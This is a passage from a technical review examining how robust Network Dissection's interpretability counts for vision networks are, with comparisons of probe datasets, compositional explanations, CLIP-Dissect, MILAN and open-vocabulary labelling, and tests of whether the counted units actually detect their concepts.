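If two networks do equally well at Net2Vec's classification task but one has far more unique detectors, the difference probably comes from how closely their concepts align with single units. If the network with fewer detectors also does worse at classification, it may lack some of the concepts.

Layer width makes the problem harder because a wider layer needs less superposition. Widening AlexNet's conv5 could therefore have raised its count without adding new concepts, by giving existing ones their own units. But width doesn't guarantee better alignment. ResNet-50's later layers are wider than any convolutional layer in VGG-16, yet its dictionary directions were less aligned with units than VGG-16's.

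Fong and Vedaldi applied Net2Vec to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, but not to ResNet-152 or DenseNet-161, the two networks with the highest counts. Both papers on Network Dissection report the rotation test only for AlexNet. It is therefore still unclear how much of the lead of ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 comes from representing more concepts and how much from representing more of them in single units.

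## Changing the concept data: how far the score depends on Broden

Network Dissection can match units only to labels in Broden, so a unit that detects an unlabelled concept may add nothing to the count. Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the method "works only as well as the underlying data set". Zhou and colleagues later gave the example of the corner of a room, which has no label in Broden. A unit that responded to every such corner and nothing else would be scored as uninterpretable. Missing labels lower the count for every network, but they distort a comparison only if Broden omits more of what one network has learned than of what another has.

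### Missing and over-coarse concepts

When Broden has no label for the concept a unit detects, the unit may get a wrong label instead of none. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection to combinations of labels and applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. One unit seemed to respond to vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label. Its best match was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

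A wrong label can also have a high score. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) probed a ResNet-50 that classifies bird species with ADE20K, the scene collection that supplies much of Broden. The best matches for the strongest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, neither of which has anything to do with identifying birds. In a Places365 network, they found a unit that seemed to respond to shop windows, which ADE20K does not label, and its match improved once they added that concept.

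Labels can also be too coarse, as with Zhou and colleagues' detector of wooden stool legs. Its mask lies entirely inside the region labelled "chair", so its IoU is the share of that region that the mask covers. If stools made up a fifth of all pixels labelled "chair", and legs made up a tenth of each stool, a perfect stool-leg detector would have an IoU of 0.02 with "chair", which is too low to count.

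Conversely, a unit may respond to something broader than any label. If its mask contains the whole labelled region and much more, the IoU is the share of the mask that the region fills. Unit 106 of Mu and Andreas's ResNet-18 responds to sports fields in general, but Network Dissection labels it "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. This is above the 0.04 cut-off, so the count goes up by one even though the label describes the unit badly.

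### Does Broden favour networks trained on Places?

Many of Broden's labels come from pictures of scenes, which could help explain why networks trained on Places usually have higher counts than those trained on ImageNet. Broden's labels also cover a larger share of Places categories than of ImageNet classes. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) found 267 of the 365 Places365 category names among Broden's labels. Broden has only 584 object labels, so at least 416 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes cannot have one of their own.

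Oikarinen and Weng also tested Network Dissection on output units, whose correct labels are known because each unit stands for a class. They used a language model to score how similar each assigned label was to the class name, with 1 for the same meaning. The average similarity was 0.67 for a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and 0.30 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. This gap somewhat overstates the difference, because the Places figure covers only the 267 units whose class name is in Broden. The headline score also excludes output units.

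Coarse labels could lower the ImageNet count in the last convolutional layer too. A unit for terriers and a unit for poodles would both match "dog" and count as one concept. The ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet matched only nine fewer objects than the one trained on Places. If Broden replaced "dog" with ten breeds, and the ImageNet network had a detector for each of them, the two networks would match the same number of objects. But finer labels might also raise the Places network's count, since the lamp units in the 2014 study each seemed to respond to a different type of lamp.

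The gap between the two versions of AlexNet is harder to explain by a lack of finer labels. The ImageNet version matched 21 objects with 49 units, so 28 units duplicated an object that another unit already matched. For finer labels to close the gap with the 40 objects of the Places version, 19 of those 28 units would each have to match a different new object, and the Places version's count would have to stay the same.

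Evidence that does not rely on Broden suggests that part of the Places advantage is real. Workers in the 2014 study described units in their own words and still found more object detectors in the scene network. *Places* (2016), which introduced the later version of the scene collection, compared the image regions that activated units in the two AlexNets. The ImageNet network had more units for parts of objects, such as the heads of dogs and people, while the Places network had more for beds, chairs and buildings. This comparison shows that the networks learn different kinds of concepts, but not that either learns more of them.

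A more decisive test would score both versions of a network twice, once with concepts labelled in pictures of scenes and once with concepts labelled in pictures of single objects. The two sets would need equal numbers of labels and similar labelled areas. If the Places network scored higher on both, its advantage would be real. If each network scored higher on the images closest to its own training data, the ranking would largely reflect the choice of Broden. A simpler check would be to ask people to name what the units that match no Broden concept respond to. If they could name many more of these units in the ImageNet network, missing labels would be the likely reason for its lower count.

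### Probing one network with two sets of images

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) kept the network fixed and changed the probe dataset. They ran Network Dissection twice on the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 images from Pascal. Both datasets are subsets of Broden with object and part labels.

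In both runs, 123 units passed the 0.04 cut-off. About half of them had very different labels in the two runs (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the full list in the appendix).

| Unit | Label with ADE20K | Label with Pascal | IoU with ADE20K | IoU with Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus | bus | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 435 | runway | airplane | 0.071 | 0.189 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
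| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |

Polysemantic units could explain such changes, since a unit that responds to both pool tables and horses might get either label. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked the 69 units and found that only 7 had an IoU above 0.04 for both concepts, so they concluded that polysemantic units were not the explanation.

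The check is weaker than it looks because a concept can be too rare in one of the collections for any unit to match it well. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. If dogs fill a tenth of those images on average, they cover 1.2% of all pixels in Pascal and 0.05% in ADE20K. A mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels can then reach an IoU of at most 0.42 in Pascal and 0.10 in ADE20K. If dogs filled only a twenty-fifth of those images, a perfect dog detector could not score above 0.04 in ADE20K. A unit could therefore respond to dogs equally well in both collections but pass in only one.

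The headline score also changes. A count of the labels in the published list gives at least 57 different concepts for the 123 units with ADE20K, but 45 for the same units with Pascal. Eleven of the units match "bus" with Pascal. These counts don't cover the whole layer, because the list omits units that passed with only one of the collections. Still, a drop of about a fifth with no change to the network is larger than many of the differences between training choices. For example, the number of unique detectors in Han and colleagues' distillation experiments varied by about 12% from the lowest method to the highest.

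Directions that combine many units were no more stable across probe datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each of 32 concepts, separately on each dataset, and compared the resulting directions in the layer. The average cosine similarity was below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation.

They recommended choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained only the network's final classification layer on each probe dataset, using the network's original predictions as the targets. The retrained layer reproduced 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20K is closer to the training data, Places365.

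This advice is sensible for describing a single network, but it is hard to follow when comparing networks. No probe dataset can be equally close to Places and to ImageNet, and if each network had its own, the counts would no longer refer to the same concepts. A common dataset keeps the concepts the same, but it may suit one of the networks better.

Many of Broden's concepts are also hard to detect from a network's features. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect them from the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. They scored these with a version of average precision that corrects for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the Places365 scene categories. Features from a network trained on Places gave similar results. If all the units of a layer together can barely detect a concept, it is not surprising that no single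 unit matches it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested Network Dissection on only one network, so they did not measure whether a new probe dataset changes the ranking of networks. Their results make such a change plausible, especially between networks with similar numbers of units that match concepts.

A simple safeguard is to check a label on images that were not used to choose it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) did this for a unit labelled "airplane" in a VGG-16 trained on Places365, testing it as an airplane classifier on ImageNet images. Running such a check on every detector would separate labels that hold generally from those that depend on one image collection.

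### Adding noise to the images

A unit's label can change even when the images look the same to a person. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise to Broden's images, left the concept labels unchanged, and repeated Network Dissection on a VGG-16 trained on Places365. The table gives the share of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer whose best-matching concept changed. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

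| Noise level | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Bernoulli noise (two values only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.02 | 5.9% | 1.2% | 12.5% |
| 0.03 | 10.2% | 7.6% | 21.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.8% | 21.7% | 41.6% |

The higher figure of 28% in the paper's abstract, for a noise level of 0.02, is for MILAN, a method that writes free-form descriptions of units. Under Network Dissection, labels in earlier layers were much more stable. Gaussian noise at a level of 0.05 changed 6.1% of the labels in conv4-3 and 0.8% in conv3-3. Comparisons between architectures use the last layer, where labels are the least stable.

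Srivastava and colleagues also adjusted pixels specifically to alter a unit's label, making the unit respond less to its original concept and more to another. By changing 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images, they changed one unit's label from "bus" to "bed", with an IoU of 0.17 for "bed". Changing fewer than 10% of the images, by at most 4/255 per pixel value, altered the labels of 96% of the units tested in the last convolutional layer. Labels for colours and textures were harder to change than those for objects, parts, scenes and materials.

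Deliberate manipulation matters most to someone who audits a network with images supplied by its developer. For researchers who all use the same copy of Broden, the random-noise result is more relevant, but the noise's effect on the count is unclear. Labels can change without altering the number of unique detectors, for example if one unit changes from "bus" to "car" and another from "car" to "bus". The percentages also seem to include units below the 0.04 cut-off, whose best label often scores only slightly higher than the runner-up. Noise also changes what the network computes, so some new labels may correctly describe new behaviour. Srivastava and colleagues reported neither new counts nor a new ranking of networks.

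### Combining Broden's labels into formulas

Mu and Andreas kept Broden's labels but allowed a unit to match a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They used the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their ResNet-18 and the usual 0.5% activation threshold. The probe images came from ADE20K and were labelled with 1,105 concepts.

Testing every possible formula would take too long, so they used a beam search. It starts with the ten single concepts that have the highest IoU. It then extends each of them with every other concept, using AND, OR or AND NOT, and keeps the ten best results. It repeats this step until the formulas reach the maximum length.

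The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, with little improvement beyond that. The "bullring" unit's IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. Its longest formula combines bullrings, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, and excludes football fields and railings. The formula is long because Broden has no label for the general idea, which a person would probably call a "sports field".

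A better fit does not always make a unit easier to understand, however. Let I be the number of pixels shared by the mask and the current label, and U the number that they cover together. Adding a concept with OR brings in c new labelled pixels, of which i lie in the mask. The new score is

IoU = (I + i) / (U + c − i)

which is higher than before whenever i/(c − i) is greater than I/U. At the average single-concept IoU of 0.059, any separate concept with more than about 5.6% of its area inside the mask raises the score. It doesn't have to be related to the first concept.

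Suppose that a unit's mask covers 100,000 pixels and beds cover 100,000, with an overlap of 18,000. The IoU for "bed" is 18,000/182,000, or 0.099. Buses cover 50,000 other pixels, 6,000 of them in the mask, so the IoU for "bed OR bus" is 24,000/226,000, or 0.106. The higher score does not make the unit clearer than one that simply detects beds. The formula describes a unit that responds to some beds and some buses, and 76% of the mask is still unexplained.

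La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, also criticised IoU because longer formulas can raise it artificially. They recommended reporting other measures alongside IoU, such as detection accuracy, which is the share of the labelled area that the mask covers. In the example, detection accuracy falls from 18% for "bed" to 16% for "bed OR bus", although the IoU rises.

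Mu and Andreas examined 128 units by hand to see what the formulas of length ten described. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination and that the other 40 responded to at least some unrelated things.

| Type of unit | Number of units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General idea with related words | 50 | towers |
| General idea with unrelated words | 28 | vertical rails |
| Narrower version of a Broden concept | 10 | water that is not blue |
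| Unrelated concepts | 40 | clean rooms, ice and igloos |

The "not blue" formula seems to capture something that a single label would miss. The unit contributes strongly to the scene category "swimming hole", and when Mu and Andreas coloured the water in such a picture blue, the network's classification changed to "grotto". Formulas can also help reveal a confusing unit. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor made the same network classify it as a clean room.

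The label still depends on how thoroughly the search explores the possible formulas. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those the same rules allow. They found that beam search missed the best formula for 10–40% of units when concepts overlapped, as colours and objects do.

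Formulas also undermine the main score, the number of unique detectors. With single concepts, each label in Mu and Andreas's network applied to 2.61 units on average, so the 512 units had about 196 different labels. When formulas could combine up to three concepts, 97% of them belonged to only one unit, and with up to ten, all of them did. The score would then count every unit above the cut-off, including those that would have shared a label under single concepts. A network could raise its score just by having more such units, which would make the advantage of wide layers even larger.

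## Replacing hand-made labels with models: segmentation networks, CLIP-Dissect and open vocabularies

Marking concepts pixel by pixel is slow, so it is hard to add missing concepts to Broden. Since 2018, researchers have increasingly used trained models to supply the labels. They can then probe a network with any images and, in some methods, any words, but the network's score also depends on how well the labelling model recognizes the concepts.

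### A segmentation network in place of Broden

Bau and colleagues first needed a substitute for Broden in *GAN Dissection*, because a generator's images have no hand-made labels. They used a segmentation network, which labels the pixels of an image. They then applied the same procedure to classifiers in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. The scoring changed little apart from the larger mask of 1%.

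Because the probe images no longer need labels, Bau and colleagues could use held-out images from Places365 to test a VGG-16 trained on that dataset. This avoids the mismatch between probe images and training data that Ramaswamy and colleagues warned about.

The concepts are still fixed, because the segmentation network learned from ADE20K's human annotations and can label only what they contain. With colour names added from pixel values, the list has 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, but no scenes or textures. Most of the parts, 1,340 of them, are the top, bottom, left and right halves that Bau and colleagues added for every object class.

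The labels also contain errors. The segmentation network's mean IoU with human annotations is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit that marked an object exactly as people do would therefore typically have an IoU of about 0.23 with the network's labels. That is well above the cut-off of 0.04, but a less precise unit could fall below it because of the network's mistakes, and no unit can match a concept that the network never finds.

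In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, conv5-3, units matched 93 concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. In conv5-1, two layers earlier, they matched 70. Using Broden, Varshneya and colleagues also counted more concepts in conv5-3 than in conv5-1, but the difference was much larger, at 119 to 62. The eight colours probably result from the larger mask. With a mask of 1%, only about 39% of it has to lie on an average colour for the unit to pass, compared with 74% for a mask of 0.5%.

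### How CLIP-Dissect labels a unit

CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, does without pixel labels altogether. It relies on CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions to place a picture close to the texts that fit it. The inputs are the network, a set of N probe images and a list of M concepts, usually the 20,000 most common English words. The method needs no training and has three steps:

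1. CLIP turns every image and every concept into a vector. The inner products of these vectors form an N × M matrix, in which each column holds the similarity of one concept to every image.
2. The network processes the same images. For each unit, the method averages the activation map over all positions, which leaves one number per image.
3. The method compares the unit's N numbers with each column of the matrix and gives the unit the concept whose column is most similar.

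Averaging discards the location of the response and can change which images rank highest. In a 7 by 7 map, a response of 10 at two positions and zero elsewhere gives an average of 0.41, while a response of 0.5 everywhere gives 0.5. An image with a small, clear instance of a concept can therefore rank below an image with a weak response everywhere.

The measure of similarity in the third step matters a great deal. With ordinary cosine similarity, the method labelled only 10.4% of ResNet-50's output units correctly, averaged over four sets of probe images. Oikarinen and Weng suggested that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. Their best measure, SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information), got 76.8% right. It looks only at a unit's 100 strongest images and asks whether a concept fits them better than it fits the strongest images of the layer's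 units in general:

score = log F(unit, concept) − log (average of F over all units in the layer)

F = product over images of [1 − w + w · p(concept | image)]

Here p is the probability CLIP assigns to the concept out of all those in the list. The weight w represents how likely the image is to belong with the unit. It falls from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others, so they don't affect the product.

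Suppose a unit has just two top images, both with a weight of 1. CLIP gives "animal" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 for these images, and "heron" probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. The products are 0.30 for "animal" and 0.12 for "heron", so "animal" fits the images better. But if the average product over the layer is 0.20 for "animal" and only 0.01 for "heron", the scores are log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and log(0.12/0.01) = 2.48, and the unit gets the label "heron". Comparing the unit with others in the layer favours specific labels over ones that fit almost anything. The actual weights are slightly below 1, so a single image that doesn't fit lowers the product sharply but can't reduce it to zero.

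### How accurate the labels are

Oikarinen and Weng tested both CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on output units. CLIP-Dissect labelled 95% of ResNet-50's output units correctly when it used ImageNet's class names as the concept list and ImageNet's validation images as probes.

The 20,000-word list lacks many class names, so the CLIP-Dissect paper scored labels from the list by how close they were in meaning to the correct class names. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.53 with ImageNet images, while Network Dissection scored 0.30 with Broden images. CLIP-Dissect scored only 0.39 when it used Broden images instead, so more than half of its lead came from probe images that suited the network better.

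The comparison on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 is fairer, because both methods used Broden's images and concepts. Of the 267 output units whose class name is in Broden, CLIP-Dissect named 155 correctly (58.05%) and Network Dissection named 117 (43.82%). CLIP-Dissect did not use Broden's annotations. Output units have no activation maps, so the test doesn't measure whether a method can locate a concept.

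Hidden units have no known correct label, so two evaluators judged whether each unit's label matched the ten images that activated it most strongly, for 500 randomly chosen units in the two ResNets. The average score was 65.5%, but this is not quite the share of units with a good label because "maybe" counted as half. Scores ranged from 41% in the fourth of five layers tested in ResNet-18 to 81.5% in the first layer of ResNet-50. The labels fit the most strongly activating images best. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 1% or 5% of a unit's activations, many were only loosely related to the label.

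CLIP-Dissect is also much faster. On the same hardware, it labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes 50 seconds, while Network Dissection took more than 4 hours.

Its main stated limitation is the loss of spatial information, which makes it hard to separate a feature from things that often appear with it. One early unit that probably detects blue got the label "underwater", and another that probably detects stripes got "zebra". The method missed a unit for white backgrounds. In the first block of ResNet-50, several units for blue and green areas got the label "snorkeling". Such labels could make an early layer seem to detect activities when it detects colours, which would distort a comparison between layers.

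The other limitation is that the method works only for images and concepts that CLIP handles well. Oikarinen and Weng gave astronomical images as a case where it might fail. On familiar subjects, it can label a unit correctly even when no probe image shows the concept, whereas Network Dissection's IoU would be zero. CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, contains no dogs or birds. With this probe dataset, CLIP-Dissect still found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units in ResNet-50's output layer and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. Apparently, the images that most activated the correctly labelled units were also the ones CLIP scored as most similar to the breed or species.

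### Can CLIP-Dissect replace the count?

CLIP-Dissect gives every unit a label, including units that respond to nothing in particular. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) reported 22 different labels for a layer of 64 units in a ResNet50V2. Without a cut-off for how well a label must fit its unit, such a count is a weak measure of interpretability, because poor labels count as much as good ones.

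Oikarinen and Weng proposed a cut-off based on the evaluators' ratings. They chose a SoftWPMI score of 0.16, the lowest score above which units had an average rating of at least 0.75. By this standard, 69.7% of units in the Places365 ResNet-18 and 77.8% in the ImageNet ResNet-50 are interpretable. The cut-off separates good labels from bad ones only roughly, since labels below it still had an average rating of 0.53.

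People's ratings do not clearly confirm ResNet-50's lead. The two evaluators rated its labels slightly higher on average (0.67 against 0.64), but rated the last of the five layers equally in both networks. In a larger study with crowd workers, ResNet-18 was slightly ahead, averaging 3.60 out of 5 against 3.53. This gap is small, given that randomly chosen words scored 2.61. The ratings measure how well a label fits, so, like the cut-off, they can miss a unit that has a clear meaning the method failed to name.

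A more serious problem is that a SoftWPMI score has no fixed scale. It depends on three things besides the unit itself.

A unit's score also depends on the rest of its layer, and falls when other units respond to the same concept. If every unit in a layer responded most strongly to the same dog pictures, in the same order, every score would be zero. The layer would have no interpretable units by this measure, although Network Dissection might count each of them as a dog detector. The highest possible score depends on the layer's width. Because the average includes the unit itself, F can be at most n times the average in a layer of n units, so the score can be at most log n, which is 6.2 for 512 units and 7.6 for 2,048.

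**The concept list.** CLIP's probabilities have to add up to 1 over the whole list, so a longer list makes them smaller. For simplicity, let each unit have one top image with a weight of 0.97. Suppose that CLIP gives a concept a probability of 0.02 for one unit's image and 0.01 on average over all units. The score is

log[(0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02)/(0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01)] = 0.22

If a longer list makes both probabilities ten times smaller, the score drops to 0.03. This is below the 0.16 cutoff, even though the concept is still twice as likely for this unit as for the average one.

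CLIP-Dissect's accuracy depends on the probe images. With the ImageNet class names as the concept list, it correctly labelled 46.2% of ResNet-50's output units using CIFAR-100, 70.5% using Broden and 95.0% using ImageNet's validation images. A comparison between an ImageNet network and a Places network could therefore reverse with the choice of images, as it could with Network Dissection.

Labels also vary when the procedure is repeated. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, a unit's most common CLIP-Dissect label came up in only 51% to 67% of runs on average, depending on the architecture. Three to six labels per unit were needed to cover 90% of the runs. Network Dissection's stability also varied a lot between architectures, and was highest on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and lowest on ConvNeXt-base.

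Near-synonyms can also inflate the number of different labels, because a list of common words, unlike Broden, contains many of them. In the Places365 ResNet-18, CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "chevrolet" where Network Dissection gave "car". If CLIP-Dissect labelled another unit "car", the two units would count as two concepts instead of one.

Researchers could solve some of these problems by using the same images and word list for every network, merging synonyms, and averaging F over one reference set of units drawn equally from all the networks. Scores would then be on the same scale, but they still wouldn't be equivalent to IoU. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a survey and test of scoring methods, classes IoU as a comparison of individual pixels with labelled data, and CLIP-Dissect's score as a comparison of whole images with a model's outputs. A unit that responds to the sky behind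 airplanes could therefore score well for "airplane" with CLIP-Dissect but not with IoU.

### Vision transformers and competing units

CLIP-Dissect needs only one number per image from each unit, so it works on networks without convolutional activation maps. Oikarinen and Weng applied it to a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. The units with the clearest labels mostly responded to places such as kitchens and highways, even though the training labels were objects. The reverse happened in the scene-trained AlexNet, whose units responded to objects. Oikarinen and Weng showed selected units and gave no count, so their result can't be used to rank ViT-B/16 against convolutional networks.

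Panousis and Chatzis (2023), in *DISCOVER*, used CLIP-Dissect to evaluate a change in architecture. They replaced the usual activation function with competition between units. Each layer's units are divided into blocks, and for each input, one unit in each block passes on its value while the others output zero. That unit is chosen at random, but units with larger responses are more likely to be chosen. With blocks of 16, 6.25% of units are active at a time.

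They trained versions of DeiT-T, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet. Accuracy was 72.2% for the ordinary network, 71.7% with blocks of 8 and 71.1% with blocks of 16. The table shows the share of output units that CLIP-Dissect labelled with the correct class name.

| Probe images | Ordinary DeiT-T | Blocks of 8 | Blocks of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 53.1% | 50.8% |
| Broden | 68.8% | 67.4% | 67.4% |
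| ImageNet validation | 95.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet validation and Broden | 95.2% | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Average of the four | 78.0% | 78.1% | 77.3% |

Panousis and Chatzis reported that the competing networks consistently did better on average, but the differences are negligible. Their published average for blocks of 16 is 78.3%, which doesn't match the four results above it. The larger gains they highlighted come from comparing a bigger transformer with ResNet-50, and the ordinary DeiT-T already did better than ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Output units are also a poor place to look for an effect, because training ties each one to a class regardless of what happens in earlier layers.

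They also tested the last hidden block, where similarity between labels and class names rose from 0.176 to 0.193 with blocks of 16. But a hidden unit has no class of its own, so it isn't clear that a label closer to a class name is better.

With competition between units, a person who wants to understand one decision has far fewer labels to read. In the last hidden block of the ordinary network, about 98% of the 768 units are active for a typical image. When units compete in blocks of 16, only 48 are active. A count of concepts over the whole layer would not show this advantage.

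### Free-form descriptions

MILAN, the method from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), generates a phrase for each unit instead of choosing one from a list. It was trained on 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 units in seven networks. For a new unit, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most strongly, with the active regions marked, and generates candidate descriptions. Like CLIP-Dissect, it then favors a description that is likely for these images but not for units in general.

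The researchers compared each method's output with descriptions people had written for networks left out of MILAN's training data. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on versions of AlexNet and ResNet-152, and Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25, where higher means closer agreement. The comparison favours MILAN somewhat, because it was trained to write like the annotators and Network Dissection gives only one label. MILAN did about as well on a vision transformer (0.34) after training only on convolutional networks. Its mistakes include describing a unit for sea life as "similar color patterns".

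Free text is as hard to count as the workers' descriptions in the 2014 study, but it is better suited to counting units of one chosen kind. To test whether blurring faces in ImageNet stops networks from learning about them, the researchers searched MILAN's descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose" and checked the units by hand. They found 213 face units in networks trained on the original images and 142, a third fewer, in the same architectures trained on blurred ones. This comparison is easier to interpret than a total over all concepts because it answers a specific question.

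### Open-vocabulary segmentation

La Rosa and Gilpin's method of November 2025 accepts any concept, as CLIP-Dissect does, but also uses location, which CLIP-Dissect ignores. The 2020 version of Network Dissection uses location too, but its list of concepts is fixed. In the new method, the user writes a list of concepts, which can include separate groups for objects, parts and colours. An open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can look for any concept described in words, marks where they appear in the probe images. The method then searches for formulas of up to three concepts, as Mu and Andreas did. It also divides each unit's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and labels each range separately.

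The table gives the average IoU for the strongest range. The first network is a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, and the second is a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart.

| Source of the labels | Places365 network | Bird network |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | 0.070 | 0.052 |
| Segmentation model with a fixed list | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| Open-vocabulary model | 0.079 | 0.077 |

For the Places365 network, all three methods used images from ADE20K, and the differences between them are small compared with the variation between units. The open-vocabulary model has a clearer advantage on the bird network. The bird images had no suitable human annotations, so the method that relies on annotations had to use ADE20K there too, and the fixed-list model's vocabulary included "bird" but not the species. In a study with 100 participants, the average rating for the labels' relevance to the bird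 task was 4.30 out of 5 for the open-vocabulary method, 2.59 for the fixed list and 1.51 for human annotations of ADE20K.

Labels can differ even when average scores are similar. For the Places365 network, formulas from human annotations and from the open-vocabulary model shared 86% of their concepts in the weakest range but only 56% in the strongest. Some differences are harmless, such as "CD player" against "video player" for what is probably the same object. In other cases the model was wrong, as when it labelled upright tanks as arcade machines. These differences would not necessarily change the number of unique concepts, but the objects counted as "detected" would be partly different.

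The choice of segmentation model also affects the scores. La Rosa and Gilpin tried five models, and the average IoU in the strongest range varied from 0.064 to 0.082 for the Places365 network and from 0.042 to 0.077 for the bird network. They had refined the list of bird concepts for the model that scored highest, which may explain part of the wider spread. The lowest of these averages is just above Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, so changing the segmentation model could move many units across it. Researchers who compare networks with this method would have to use the same segmentation model, as well as the same images and concepts.

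La Rosa and Gilpin also scored 50 randomly chosen units from an AlexNet and 50 from a DenseNet-161, both trained on Places365. They used these samples to compare sources of labels and did not count how many different concepts each network's 50 units matched. Counting concepts in samples of equal size would remove much of the advantage that wide layers have in the original count.

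## Whether counted units detect their concepts and matter to the network

A unit enters the count when its strongest activations overlap the regions labelled with a concept. Calling it a "bus detector" also suggests that it responds to most buses and to little else, and that the network relies on it to recognize buses. Researchers have tested the first claim with measures from signal detection theory, and the second mainly by switching units off.

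### Hits and false alarms

A unit can be treated as a detector that fires whenever its activation exceeds a threshold. Its precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Its hit rate is the share of the concept's images that make it fire, and its false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that make it fire. A detector with a very high threshold can have excellent precision and still miss nearly all of the concept's images.

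In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found that units in AlexNet can respond precisely to a class yet miss most of its images. They recorded 5,210 units in conv5 and the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7, using 721,536 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly. Their main example is a unit in fc6. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 show Monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. The 2014 study of scene networks required only 0.75. But those 59 images are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the set, and 72 of the Monarch images do not activate the unit at all. When the threshold was high enough to exclude every image from another class, the best unit in the three layers responded to 8% of its class.

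Lowering the threshold detects more Monarch butterflies, but also lets in more images of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that maximizes informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. This unit's maximum informedness was 0.82. They reported that over 99% of the images above that threshold were not Monarchs. They called this share the false-alarm rate, although it is the share of alarms that are wrong.

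The figure mostly reflects how rare Monarchs are. The hit rate can't exceed 94%, because 72 butterflies produce no response, so an informedness of 0.82 means the false-alarm rate is at most about 12%. There are 580 other images for every Monarch, so a 12% rate gives about 70 false alarms for each correct detection, even though the unit separates butterflies from other things fairly well.

### The published "bus" detectors

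The Monarch unit is in a layer that Network Dissection does not score. Gale and colleagues therefore also tested units that Zhou and colleagues had published as bus detectors in GoogLeNet and VGG-16. The test used 100,000 ImageNet images, 300 of which belonged to the classes school bus, trolleybus and minibus. Precision here is the share of buses among the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly.

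| Network and training data | Published bus detectors | Highest IoU for "bus" | Mean activation of that unit, buses against other images | Its precision | Best precision of any bus detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 0.11 | 72.5 against 22.8 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 17 | 0.17 | 41.0 against 11.8 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 7 | 0.15 | 131.9 against 16.1 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

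On average, all three top units respond more strongly to images of buses than to other images, but none detects buses reliably. Of the 100 images that most strongly activate the VGG-16 unit, 45 show buses. That is 150 times as many as chance would give, but only 15% of the bus images in the set. A second VGG-16 unit with the same IoU had 53 bus images in its top 100. None of the 49 published detectors reached a precision of 0.75. Gale and colleagues concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

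A defender of Network Dissection could reply that the method measures whether the places where a unit responds most strongly tend to lie on buses, in pictures where someone has marked the buses, and that it was never claimed to classify whole images. ImageNet gives each picture one label, so a correct response to a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" would count as a false alarm. Gale and colleagues tested how well the unit's label carries over to different images and a different task. They didn't rerun Network Dissection, so they have not shown that any published IoU is wrong.

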